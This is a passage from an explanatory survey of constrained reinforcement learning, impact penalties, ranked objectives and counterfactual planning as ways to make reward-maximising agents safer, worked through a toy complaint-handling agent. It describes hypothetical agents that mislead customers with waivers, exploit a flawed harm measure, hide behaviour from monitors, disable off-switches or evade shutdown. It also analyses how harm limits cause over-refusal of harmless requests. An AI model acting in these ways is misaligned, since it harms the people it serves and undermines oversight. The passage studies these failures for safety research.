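The 25% policy meets the limit exactly, but a quarter of quiet customers suffer a harm of 9, three times the limit. The agent also treats customers with identical complaints differently at random. A limit on average harm applies to the company's conduct as a whole, so it doesn't protect any particular customer.

Pooling different people under one budget makes this worse. Suppose half of all customers are vocal and the company applies the budget of 3 to everyone together. The agent gives vocal customers the partial refund anyway, because it earns the most, and they suffer a harm of only 1. The budget then allows an average harm of 5 among quiet customers, which the agent reaches by sending the waiver to half of them.

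A constrained process can have any number of limits, so one remedy is to set a separate limit on expected harm for each group. With a limit of 1 for each, both groups would get the partial refund. But the designers must know in advance which groups to protect, and a learned agent may sort customers by a trait the designers did not anticipate.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, built the best-known version of this design for language models. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. A single preference combines judgements of helpfulness and harm, and the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the more harmful one. For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer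 is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses on each quality. Workers agreed in 69.00% of cases on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

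The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the safety data trained a cost model, *C*. The cost model learns both which of two responses is more harmful and whether each is harmful at all. With *x* for the user's prompt, *y* for a response and σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, it treats these as

$$P(y_1\text{ more harmful than }y_2)=\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big),\qquad P(y\text{ harmful})=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

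A cost of zero is thus the border between safe and unsafe, and safe responses have negative costs.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead. The multiplier rose and fell as in the toy loop, except that they updated its logarithm, which keeps it positive. *BeaverTails* (2023), a slightly earlier paper on the same kind of safety data, had already used an adaptive multiplier this way.

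Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. They also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons, human evaluators also rated the final model far more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

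The drop to 2.45% resulted from the whole procedure, including new labels and attack prompts in each round. A separate comparison gives better evidence about the effect of the moving multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The moderate weights improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

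The experiment is three years old. It covered only single questions and answers, with no long conversations or tool use, and its base model was weak even in 2023.

### Limits on single responses and on the worst cases

Peng and colleagues showed that limiting the average cost, rather than the cost of every response, can leave some responses unsafe, a problem they call "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the limit is satisfied, although the second response is unsafe. They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit but nearly half of whose responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the algorithm had no violation to correct.

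Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big]$$

This quantity is zero only if no response is unsafe, so a very safe answer can no longer offset a dangerous one. The algorithm optimises safe responses only for helpfulness and applies the harm penalty only to unsafe ones. The penalty's weight never falls and is capped.

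Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the released Safe RLHF model, both built from Alpaca-7B. The cost model classified 90.58% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, compared with 96.08% for RePO. The Safe RLHF model's average cost was −12.50, far below the limit of zero, even though more than 9% of its responses exceeded that limit. On a second model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, 76.74% of responses were safe with Safe RLHF and 91.46% with RePO. RePO, which applies the limit to every response, produced fewer violations in both tests but did not eliminate them.

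A limit on tail risk falls between an average and a rule for every case. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst cases, for instance the worst 10%. If *Q*(*q*) is the cost that a share *q* of cases do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1}Q(q)\,dq$$

and α = 0.9 gives the worst 10%. The next table applies a limit of 3 to the quiet customer in each of these ways.

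| What must stay at or below 3 | Best policy | Expected profit | Expected harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Waiver always | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Average harm | Partial refund 75%, waiver 25% | 6.25 | 3 | 9 |
| Average of the worst 10% | Partial refund 97.5%, waiver 2.5% | 5.125 | 1.2 | 9 |
| Harm in every case | Partial refund always | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The tail limit cuts waivers from one in four to one in forty. A few customers still suffer a harm of 9, and only the setting in the last row protects all of them. An action filter that bans both the waiver and stalling gives the same result as that setting.

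*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested tail limits on a model with 3 billion parameters. Its method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model and lets designers choose which part to weight. The version weighted like CVaR produced 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. It did slightly worse than Safe RLHF on average cost, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on the tail.

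Those percentages come from the same cost model that guided the training. Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. It rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, worse on 24.9% and tied on the rest. That advantage is weak, given that there were only three training runs, with a spread of about 7 points between them.

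Other successors to Safe RLHF address different weaknesses. The original method gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original update rule and extends the method to prompts with images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to use less memory and computing power than methods that train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. It builds on a technique that learns more directly from human comparisons.

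All of these methods build the limit into the network's weights, so nothing measures expected harm once the model is in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the base model frozen and trades off reward against harm by adjusting how the system generates text. A company could then in principle change its tolerance for harm without retraining the model.

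### A test on robots

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Each breach of a safety rule added 1 to the cost. The rules covered collisions in tight corners, collisions with obstacles no longer in the camera's view, damage to fragile items, objects knocked from precarious positions, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

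Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, an earlier method trained only for task success, had settled at.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

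The total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%. The average success rate rose by about 3 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 3.85%. Safety may have improved without reducing success because a robot that keeps bumping into furniture also does its tasks badly. FLaRe's failed runs tended to be its high-cost runs. Shields also benefited from this overlap between safety and task performance in the water tank and the grid worlds.

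A limit on average cost permits rare severe harm, but training under one also made the worst runs less harmful here. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA's upper bound on a run's cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. When they gave the robots impossible tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20 and FLaRe's was 71.68.

But a limit set relative to an unsafe predecessor can still be lax. On the hardest task, the robot stayed within a fifth of FLaRe's cost but still broke a safety rule about eight times per run. The result also depended on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without the planned hazards, its cost on the search task rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. Changing just the colours in the scenes raised the cost of the hardest task to 15.3. They also ran the trained policy on a physical robot that picked up objects,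 but they report only demonstrations and give no violation rates.

*VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective and not enforcing a boundary while the robot moves. It proposes a separate constraint layer that needs no training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate the region in which the robot can still stay safe, much as a shield does. The algorithm trains the robot to maximise reward inside that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains under a similar limit but predicts future costs with a learned video model of the world.

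### What the limit costs in usefulness

In the complaint example, a budget of 3 reduces profit from 10 to 6.25, and a limit on every case reduces it to 5. Measurements on language models are less consistent. In Dai and colleagues' study, human evaluators found the final model more helpful than the original. Peng and colleagues used a reward model to score helpfulness and found that Safe RLHF lowered the average by 0.71 on Alpaca-7B and by 1.20 on Llama 3.2. These results may be compatible, because evaluators who compare whole answers may value things that a reward model scores differently.

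A stricter limit does not always reduce performance further. In Peng and colleagues' tests, RePO was safer than Safe RLHF and raised helpfulness, by 1.01 and 0.16. Chittepu and colleagues' CVaR version, however, lost to Safe RLHF on helpfulness more often than it won, though four of their other weightings matched it. In the robot tests, Zhang and colleagues found that tightening the limit from 20% to 10% of FLaRe's safety cost might slightly reduce success. They also tested a version of FLaRe that had no limit and instead subtracted safety costs from the reward. Its success rate on the hardest task fell from 60.5% to 45%, but because it used a penalty rather than a limit, this is little evidence of how constraints affect success.

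A common complaint about safety training is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. A limit on harm can encourage over-refusal because a refusal is rated as low in harm whatever the request. An inaccurate cost model makes the problem worse. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or unsafe. Suppose it has the same error rate on harmful and harmless responses, and 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. It would then flag about 86 harmful responses and 128 harmless ones, so training would discourage more harmless responses than harmful ones.

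Another complaint is that safety training weakens a model's reasoning. An average helpfulness score can't distinguish this from other problems, because it falls whether a model refuses too often, answers vaguely or makes more mistakes in arithmetic. Dai, Peng, Chittepu and their colleagues all compare their models on helpfulness and harmlessness, but these scores don't show how many harmless requests the constrained models refuse or how much reasoning accuracy, if any, they lose. To measure both, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the constraint, then test each version on harmless but alarming-sounding requests and on mathematical problems. Comparing a constrained model with one that has had no safety training would not be enough, since ordinary safety fine-tuning without a constraint could cause the same losses.

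### When the cost model is itself a proxy

With a limit on expected harm, designers have to capture part of what they want in the measure of harm instead of the reward. The trained system keeps measured harm within the limit, but a learned cost model only approximates the harm that people care about. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the cost model as well as to the reward.

Suppose the complaint agent finds a reworded waiver that still earns 10 and does a harm of 9, but the cost model scores its harm as 1. Whatever the multiplier, this waiver beats the partial refund, which has the same measured harm and half the profit. The agent sends it to every quiet customer. Measured harm is now 1, below the limit of 3, so the multiplier falls to zero and training stops penalising harm. Limiting harm in the worst 10% of cases, or in every case, would not help, because the waiver scores 1 each time.

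Among responses with the same measured cost, the maximiser favours those with the highest reward. If harmful responses tend to receive higher rewards, as in the complaint example, the maximiser will find responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. A cost model that is accurate on ordinary responses may therefore be much less accurate on the ones a trained agent produces.

The existing experiments are consistent with this worry but do not establish it. In Peng and colleagues' evaluation, the cost model rated 90.58% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe, while GPT-4 rated 51.16% safe. GPT-4's ratings were already lower before training, at 23.74% compared with 43.99%, but the gap grew from 20 points to 39. This could reflect exploitation of the cost model or simply harder prompts, since most of GPT-4's prompts came from other datasets. GPT-4's ratings are also only a proxy for safety.

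Dai and colleagues' drop from 53.08% to 2.45% is stronger evidence because people, not the cost model, made those judgements. Between rounds, the researchers also updated the cost model with new labels on the current model's responses, including responses to successful attacks. This catches only errors that a crowdworker can recognise, so it would miss a waiver that misleads the crowdworker as well as the customer.

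In SafeVLA's simulated homes, the simulator records each collision directly, so a robot can't benefit from a collision being misjudged. It can still cause kinds of damage that no rule covers. Outside a simulator, developers often can't measure collisions directly, and ShieldVLA trains its safety estimates on scores that another AI model assigns to camera images.

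## Adding penalties for side effects and ranking the objectives

Designers who don't want to set a limit on harm can instead add terms to the reward that penalise it, choosing the size of the penalties themselves. Holtman suggests combining profit with terms that penalise gaming, law-breaking, deceit and the manipulation of human oversight. He observes that researchers often point out that nobody can write a fully correct reward function, but seldom go on to write one that is as correct as humanly possible. A company that deploys a reward maximiser has to write a reward function anyway, and if it keeps that function a trade secret, nobody else can learn from it.

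### Putting a price on harm

One of Holtman's suggested terms multiplies any fine by 100. In the complaint example, this raises the expected fine for sending a quiet customer the misleading waiver from 2 to 200, so the waiver scores 12 − 200 = −188. Stalling scores −91, and both actions score lower with a vocal customer. The partial refund never leads to a fine and still scores 5, so the agent gives it to both types of customer.

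Holtman warns that the larger fine arguably improves alignment only when all mistreated customers are equally likely to report the company. Suppose a third type of customer is so timid that the expected fine for a waiver is 0.05. The waiver then scores 12 − 5 = 7 and beats the partial refund. The larger fine protects quiet customers, but the agent still gains by finding even quieter ones, such as people who have never heard of the regulator.

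Holtman considers it safer to penalise incorrect treatment directly, using a hand-coded measure that the stakeholders have agreed on. If the harm column is that measure, the agent's choice depends on the weight (the penalty per unit of harm).

| Penalty per unit of harm | Choice for a quiet customer | Net profit | Harm | Choice for a vocal customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.625 | Misleading waiver | 10 | 9 | Partial refund |
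| Between 0.625 and 3 | Partial refund | 5 | 1 | Partial refund |
| Above 3 | Full refund | 2 | 0 | Full refund |

In the previous section, a training algorithm found the weight of 0.625 by adjusting the penalty to fit a budget. Here the designers have to choose the weight without knowing where the boundaries are, and a small error near 0.625 changes the quiet customer's harm from 1 to 9. A penalty that rises faster than harm leaves more room for error. If the designers square the harm before weighting it, a quiet customer gets the partial refund at any weight from about 0.09 to 3. The highest workable weight is 35 times the lowest, compared with about five times in the table.

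Goodhart's law also applies to the measure of harm used in a penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work by Gao and colleagues showing that the gap between a learned score and real quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach a system to hide it instead of giving it up.

### Penalising changes that nobody listed

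A harm penalty covers only the harms that someone thought to measure. The designers of a factory robot would have to list spilled paint, broken conveyor belts, injured workers and much else. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs no such list. AUP relies on the fact that damage usually interferes with many goals at once, as spilled paint does with every goal that requires a clean floor. A robot that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals has therefore probably stayed able to pursue the one its designers should have given it, so they can still correct their mistake.

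The designers supply *N* auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need not include the correct one. For each, the agent learns *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*), the discounted reward it could still collect after action *a* if it pursued only that goal from then on. It compares this with the value after doing nothing, written ∅:

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

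The numerator adds up the changes in what the agent could achieve. The denominator rescales the total so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The designers choose λ, and a larger value makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the complaint agent has two auxiliary goals, to get the customer compensated and to keep the company's cash. If it does nothing, it can still achieve 10 on each. A signed waiver closes the claim and reduces the compensation figure to 0. A full refund reduces the cash figure to 0, and a partial refund reduces it to 5. Stalling changes neither. This gives the following scores for a quiet customer.

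| Action | Net profit | Total change | Change ÷ 20 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Partial refund | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Stalling | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Misleading waiver | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

Once the penalty weight λ is above 4, the agent stops sending the waiver, although nobody specified that waivers are bad. But it then stalls, and no value of λ will make it pay a refund, because the penalty counts a refund as a change even when the company owes it to the customer. The method suits tasks in which leaving things alone is acceptable, so it is a poor fit for handling complaints, which require action.

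The penalty can stop an agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' test grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The fraction in the formula therefore equalled 1. Finishing was worth 1 − λ, so at any λ above 1 the agent never went to the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too bold.

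### What counts as doing nothing

An impact penalty needs a baseline state with which to compare the agent's effects. Turner and colleagues considered three baselines. Using the most obvious one, the starting state, means penalising the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The vase would have been destroyed without the robot, so putting it back reduces the penalty.

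Turner and colleagues use stepwise inaction, which compares acting with doing nothing at each separate step. The robot is penalised once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actually being shut down would give 250. The basic version of AUP failed the off-switch test for this reason. Turner and colleagues' remedy is to use a world model to predict what would happen if the agent kept doing nothing for several more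 steps.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in an agent's ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from its operators before they can shut it down increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without a penalty.

### Side effects in SafeLife

The first tests used worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. An agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns that don't affect its reward, and it can disturb some of them just by coming close. The side-effect score compares the final green cells with how they would have developed without the agent.

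Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, although it was not designed to track green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise this reward, then trained on the real task while the penalty weight λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no penalty.

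| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did better on side effects than the AUP agent in two of the tasks where little changed by itself, but it earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it wandered and usually earned nothing. The choice of baseline mattered most in environments that change without the agent, such as a company's market.

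When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although more had helped in the earlier grid worlds, and they could not explain why. They tested most of the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

These experiments are six years old. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since adapted the method to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary *Q*-values, which are hard to compute for such agents, with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. The weight changes while the system is in use:

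$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the loss after an action (for example, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), α is the violation rate the designers will accept, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, each violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05, so the changes cancel out when one action in 20 is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate converges to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their tests on software tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that records ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward.

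The proof assumes that enough caution makes the agent safe, so the default action must be harmless. If the complaint agent's default is to leave messages unanswered, raising λ only makes it leave more of them unanswered. With the full refund as the default, the same two auxiliary scores would make the agent pay full refunds once λ passed 0.6. Someone must also observe the loss after each action. If the company learns of violations only through complaints, it will count mistreated customers who don't complain as safe outcomes, and λ will fall.

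### Ranking instead of weighing

Enough profit can outweigh any finite penalty, as the earlier example of a customer with a larger claim showed. The philosophical paper *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls this kind of failure "boundary trading", in which a system trades off values that should be categorical limits. Designers can avoid it by ranking the objectives in what is called a lexicographic order. The agent compares actions on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

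If the complaint agent ranks least harm first and profit second, it always gives the full refund, because that is the only action with a harm of 0. The company earns 2 per customer instead of 5 to avoid a harm of 1 that few people would worry about. Whenever harm is measured on a fine scale, profit will rarely affect the choice, because two actions will almost never tie on harm. Designers can soften the ranking by treating all harms up to some tolerance as equal. With a tolerance of 1, the full and partial refunds tie on harm, and the agent chooses the partial refund because it earns more.

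A ranking depends heavily on the accuracy of its first measure. If a reworded waiver has a measured harm of 0, it ties with the full refund on harm and ranks higher because its profit is 10 rather than 2.

### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi's workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, uses ranked objectives to keep an assistant corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown. He studies a version of the off-switch game in which an assistant and a human each see part of a situation. The assistant can send messages and then has three options: act at once and bypass the switch, propose an action and wait, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

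Instead of one reward, the assistant has five scores, which Nayebi calls utility heads. They are listed here from highest to lowest priority.

| Head | What scores well | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the human's decision | −1 to 1 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off-switch as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | −1 or 1 |
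| Low impact | Changing little, by a version of AUP for assistants that can't see everything | −1 to 0 |
| Task reward | Being useful in the ordinary sense | −*B* to *B* |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the heads, with weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub> in decreasing order. A weighted sum normally allows trade-offs, but Nayebi requires gaps between the weights that are large enough to rule them out:

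$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The constant |*c*<sub>min</sub>| is the smallest low-impact penalty that has to outweigh the task reward. If *B* = 1 and |*c*<sub>min</sub>| = 0.5, the weights 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Acting without approval moves the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 22 points. The most an assistant could gain by acting is 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task, or 19 in total. Waiting leaves the switch working, so acting can't raise the switch-access score. The gaps between the weights preserve the ranking only because the task reward has a ceiling. Without one, a large enough task reward could outweigh the other heads.

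Nayebi's first theorem is that, under these conditions, every optimal assistant in the one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact to the minimum. It pursues its task only within those limits. This obedience greatly reduces performance, because the assistant asks for approval every time. A complaint agent built this way would send every reply to a clerk first, so the company would save much less labour than it hoped.

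The truthfulness head checks only whether each statement is true, so a waiver of true but misleading sentences would get the highest score. Nayebi relies on the low-impact head to block statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. That requires an auxiliary goal that reflects what the customer loses by signing.

### What the theorems require

Real systems would have to learn the five heads from data, and they would make mistakes. The second theorem covers this case for a single round. It assumes that the learned total is never off by more than ε<sub>model</sub> and that the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε<sub>ctrl</sub>. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

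$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}\right)$$

Each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the three gap conditions, after multiplying out the fractions. For the weights above, the margins are 3, 5 and 0.5, and the first bracket is about 2.5. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% with a perfect planner requires the learned total to be accurate to within about 0.001, although deference alone can change it by 22.

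The paper's abstract describes heads learned to a small mean-squared error, an average. The theorem requires a bound on the largest error across all possible histories, which machine learning rarely provides.

The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to assistants that create other agents, which inherit the same five heads. Its condition on the margins is much stricter than it looks. Each Δ must be larger than

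$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\right)$$

The third margin is always smaller than α<sub>4</sub>, so α<sub>4</sub> and the larger weights α<sub>3</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> must all exceed ε<sub>0</sub>. The first margin then requires α<sub>1</sub> to exceed 2ε<sub>0</sub>. The sum in the bracket therefore exceeds 5ε<sub>0</sub>, which is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/11. Such an assistant gives the next step less than a tenth of the weight of the present one, whereas Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 in their grid worlds. The bound also weakens quickly as rounds are added. At γ = 0.09, one of its factors is almost 17,000 after five rounds.

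The same theorem guarantees that people will be better off on balance if the errors are small enough. But this guarantee requires the task utility in every safe situation to be at least *B*, which is also its maximum. Even if that holds, the permitted error is zero. The many-round theorem therefore establishes almost nothing about an assistant that plans ahead, though this doesn't show that the design would fail over long horizons.

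Nayebi also proves that if attackers might have rewritten an agent's values, no program can decide for every such agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. A program that could do so would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and that is known to be impossible. It is feasible, however, to check whether an agent violates corrigibility within a fixed number of steps.

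In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) called the design the "first implementable framework for corrigibility" and suggested how to approximate each head with current language models. For example, the deference head could use the probability that the model assigns to a stop signal, and the truthfulness head could check facts against retrieved documents. In the workshop version, Nayebi claims a complete formal solution within the off-switch game but says that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". Neither version reports an experiment, so nobody has yet shown that a model can learn the five heads accurately enough.

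### Language models asked to balance objectives

Developers could instead describe several objectives to a language model and ask it to balance them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works over long runs by giving two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple text simulations. In each simulation, the model chose one or two whole numbers per step for 100 steps, and saw its past choices and a separate reward for each objective.

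In one simulation, the model had to harvest a resource without exhausting it. In two others, it had to keep one or two quantities near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. Raising a quantity earned 1 point per unit, but if the quantity ended up outside a band of 10 around the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target. A model that kept raising a quantity would soon lose far more than it gained.

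In the last simulation, the model could add up to 10 units per step, split between two totals that started at 110 and 120. The reward for adding to a total shrank as it grew, and the model lost points if the totals drifted apart. Adding all 10 units to the smaller total earns about 8.7 points and makes the totals equal. Adding them to the larger total earns about 8.0 points and incurs an imbalance penalty of 9. The balanced choice is therefore the most rewarding, and the model can't gain by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

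In some runs, the models succeeded for all 100 steps. In many others, they behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then either maximised one objective and neglected the rest or pushed a quantity far past its target. These failures began long before the history filled the models' context windows. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that, although the models seemed to understand the objectives, they drifted towards behaving like a runaway maximiser.

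The evidence is limited. Each model had ten runs per simulation, the researchers identified many of the patterns by reading the logs, and both models are far weaker than current ones. The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the runaway choices may be a form of self-imitation, in which a model repeats and extends the pattern of its own earlier answers. If so, a shorter history might help more than a better description of the objectives.

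## Planning with a deliberately incorrect world model

A maximiser's choices depend on its predictions as well as its reward, so designers can try to make it safer by altering what it predicts. People do something similar when they deliberately ignore facts. Holtman gives the example of a business owner who treats men and women alike despite knowing that one group is more profitable. The owner still wants profit, but makes certain decisions as if the difference didn't exist.

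*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) sets out a method for building machines that plan with a deliberately incorrect world model. Holtman had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving, but engineers could apply the method to any agent that plans with an explicit world model.

### Two worlds in one agent

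A counterfactual planner repeats five steps:

1. It observes the real world and adds what it sees to a record of past states and actions.
2. A learning algorithm uses the record to build a model that predicts, as accurately as possible, what follows from each action.
3. The agent uses this model to construct a planning world, which differs from the real one in ways that the designers have chosen.
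4. It finds the policy that earns the most reward in the planning world.
5. It performs that policy's first action in the real world.

If *p* is the planning world and *s* the current state of the real one, the agent's action is

$$a=\pi_p^{*}(s),\qquad \pi_p^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

"Counterfactual" means the designers change one part of a model and leave the rest unchanged. Holtman illustrates this with a game in which a player adds the numbers rolled on a green die and a red die. If the red die had a six on every face, the average score would rise from 7 to 9.5, but the green die would behave as before.

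Holtman draws each world as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one item directly influences another. The graph of the real world has rows of states, actions and records. Arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from all three to the record. Arrows also run from the record and the current state to the next action, because what the agent has learned affects what it does. The graph of the planning world has the same states and actions, but it has no records and adds a reward at each step.

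These graphs show what an agent has a reason to influence. In the planning world, an item matters to the agent only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Otherwise the agent is indifferent to it, which Holtman defines to mean that designers could force the item to take any value without changing the agent's expected reward. To make an agent indifferent to something, designers find every such path through it and delete or reroute an arrow on each one. Deleting all the rewards would also work, but the agent would then do nothing useful, so designers want to cut as little as possible.

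### Taking the fines out of the complaint agent's plans

In the complaint example, the path runs from the agent's reply to the customer's report, then to the regulator's fine and the company's profit. Holtman suggests removing the regulator from the world model so the agent can no longer treat a fine as a price. The next table shows what the agent would do and what would happen in the real world, where the fines still exist.

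| What the agent plans with | Choice for a quiet customer | Real net profit | Harm | Choice for a vocal customer | Real net profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Misleading waiver | 10 | 9 | Partial refund | 5 | 1 |
| No fines | Misleading waiver | 10 | 9 | Misleading waiver | 3 | 9 |
| No fines, and a legality filter that bans the waiver | Stalling | 8 | 6 | Stalling | 4 | 6 |
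| Every customer is vocal | Partial refund | 5 | 1 | Partial refund | 5 | 1 |

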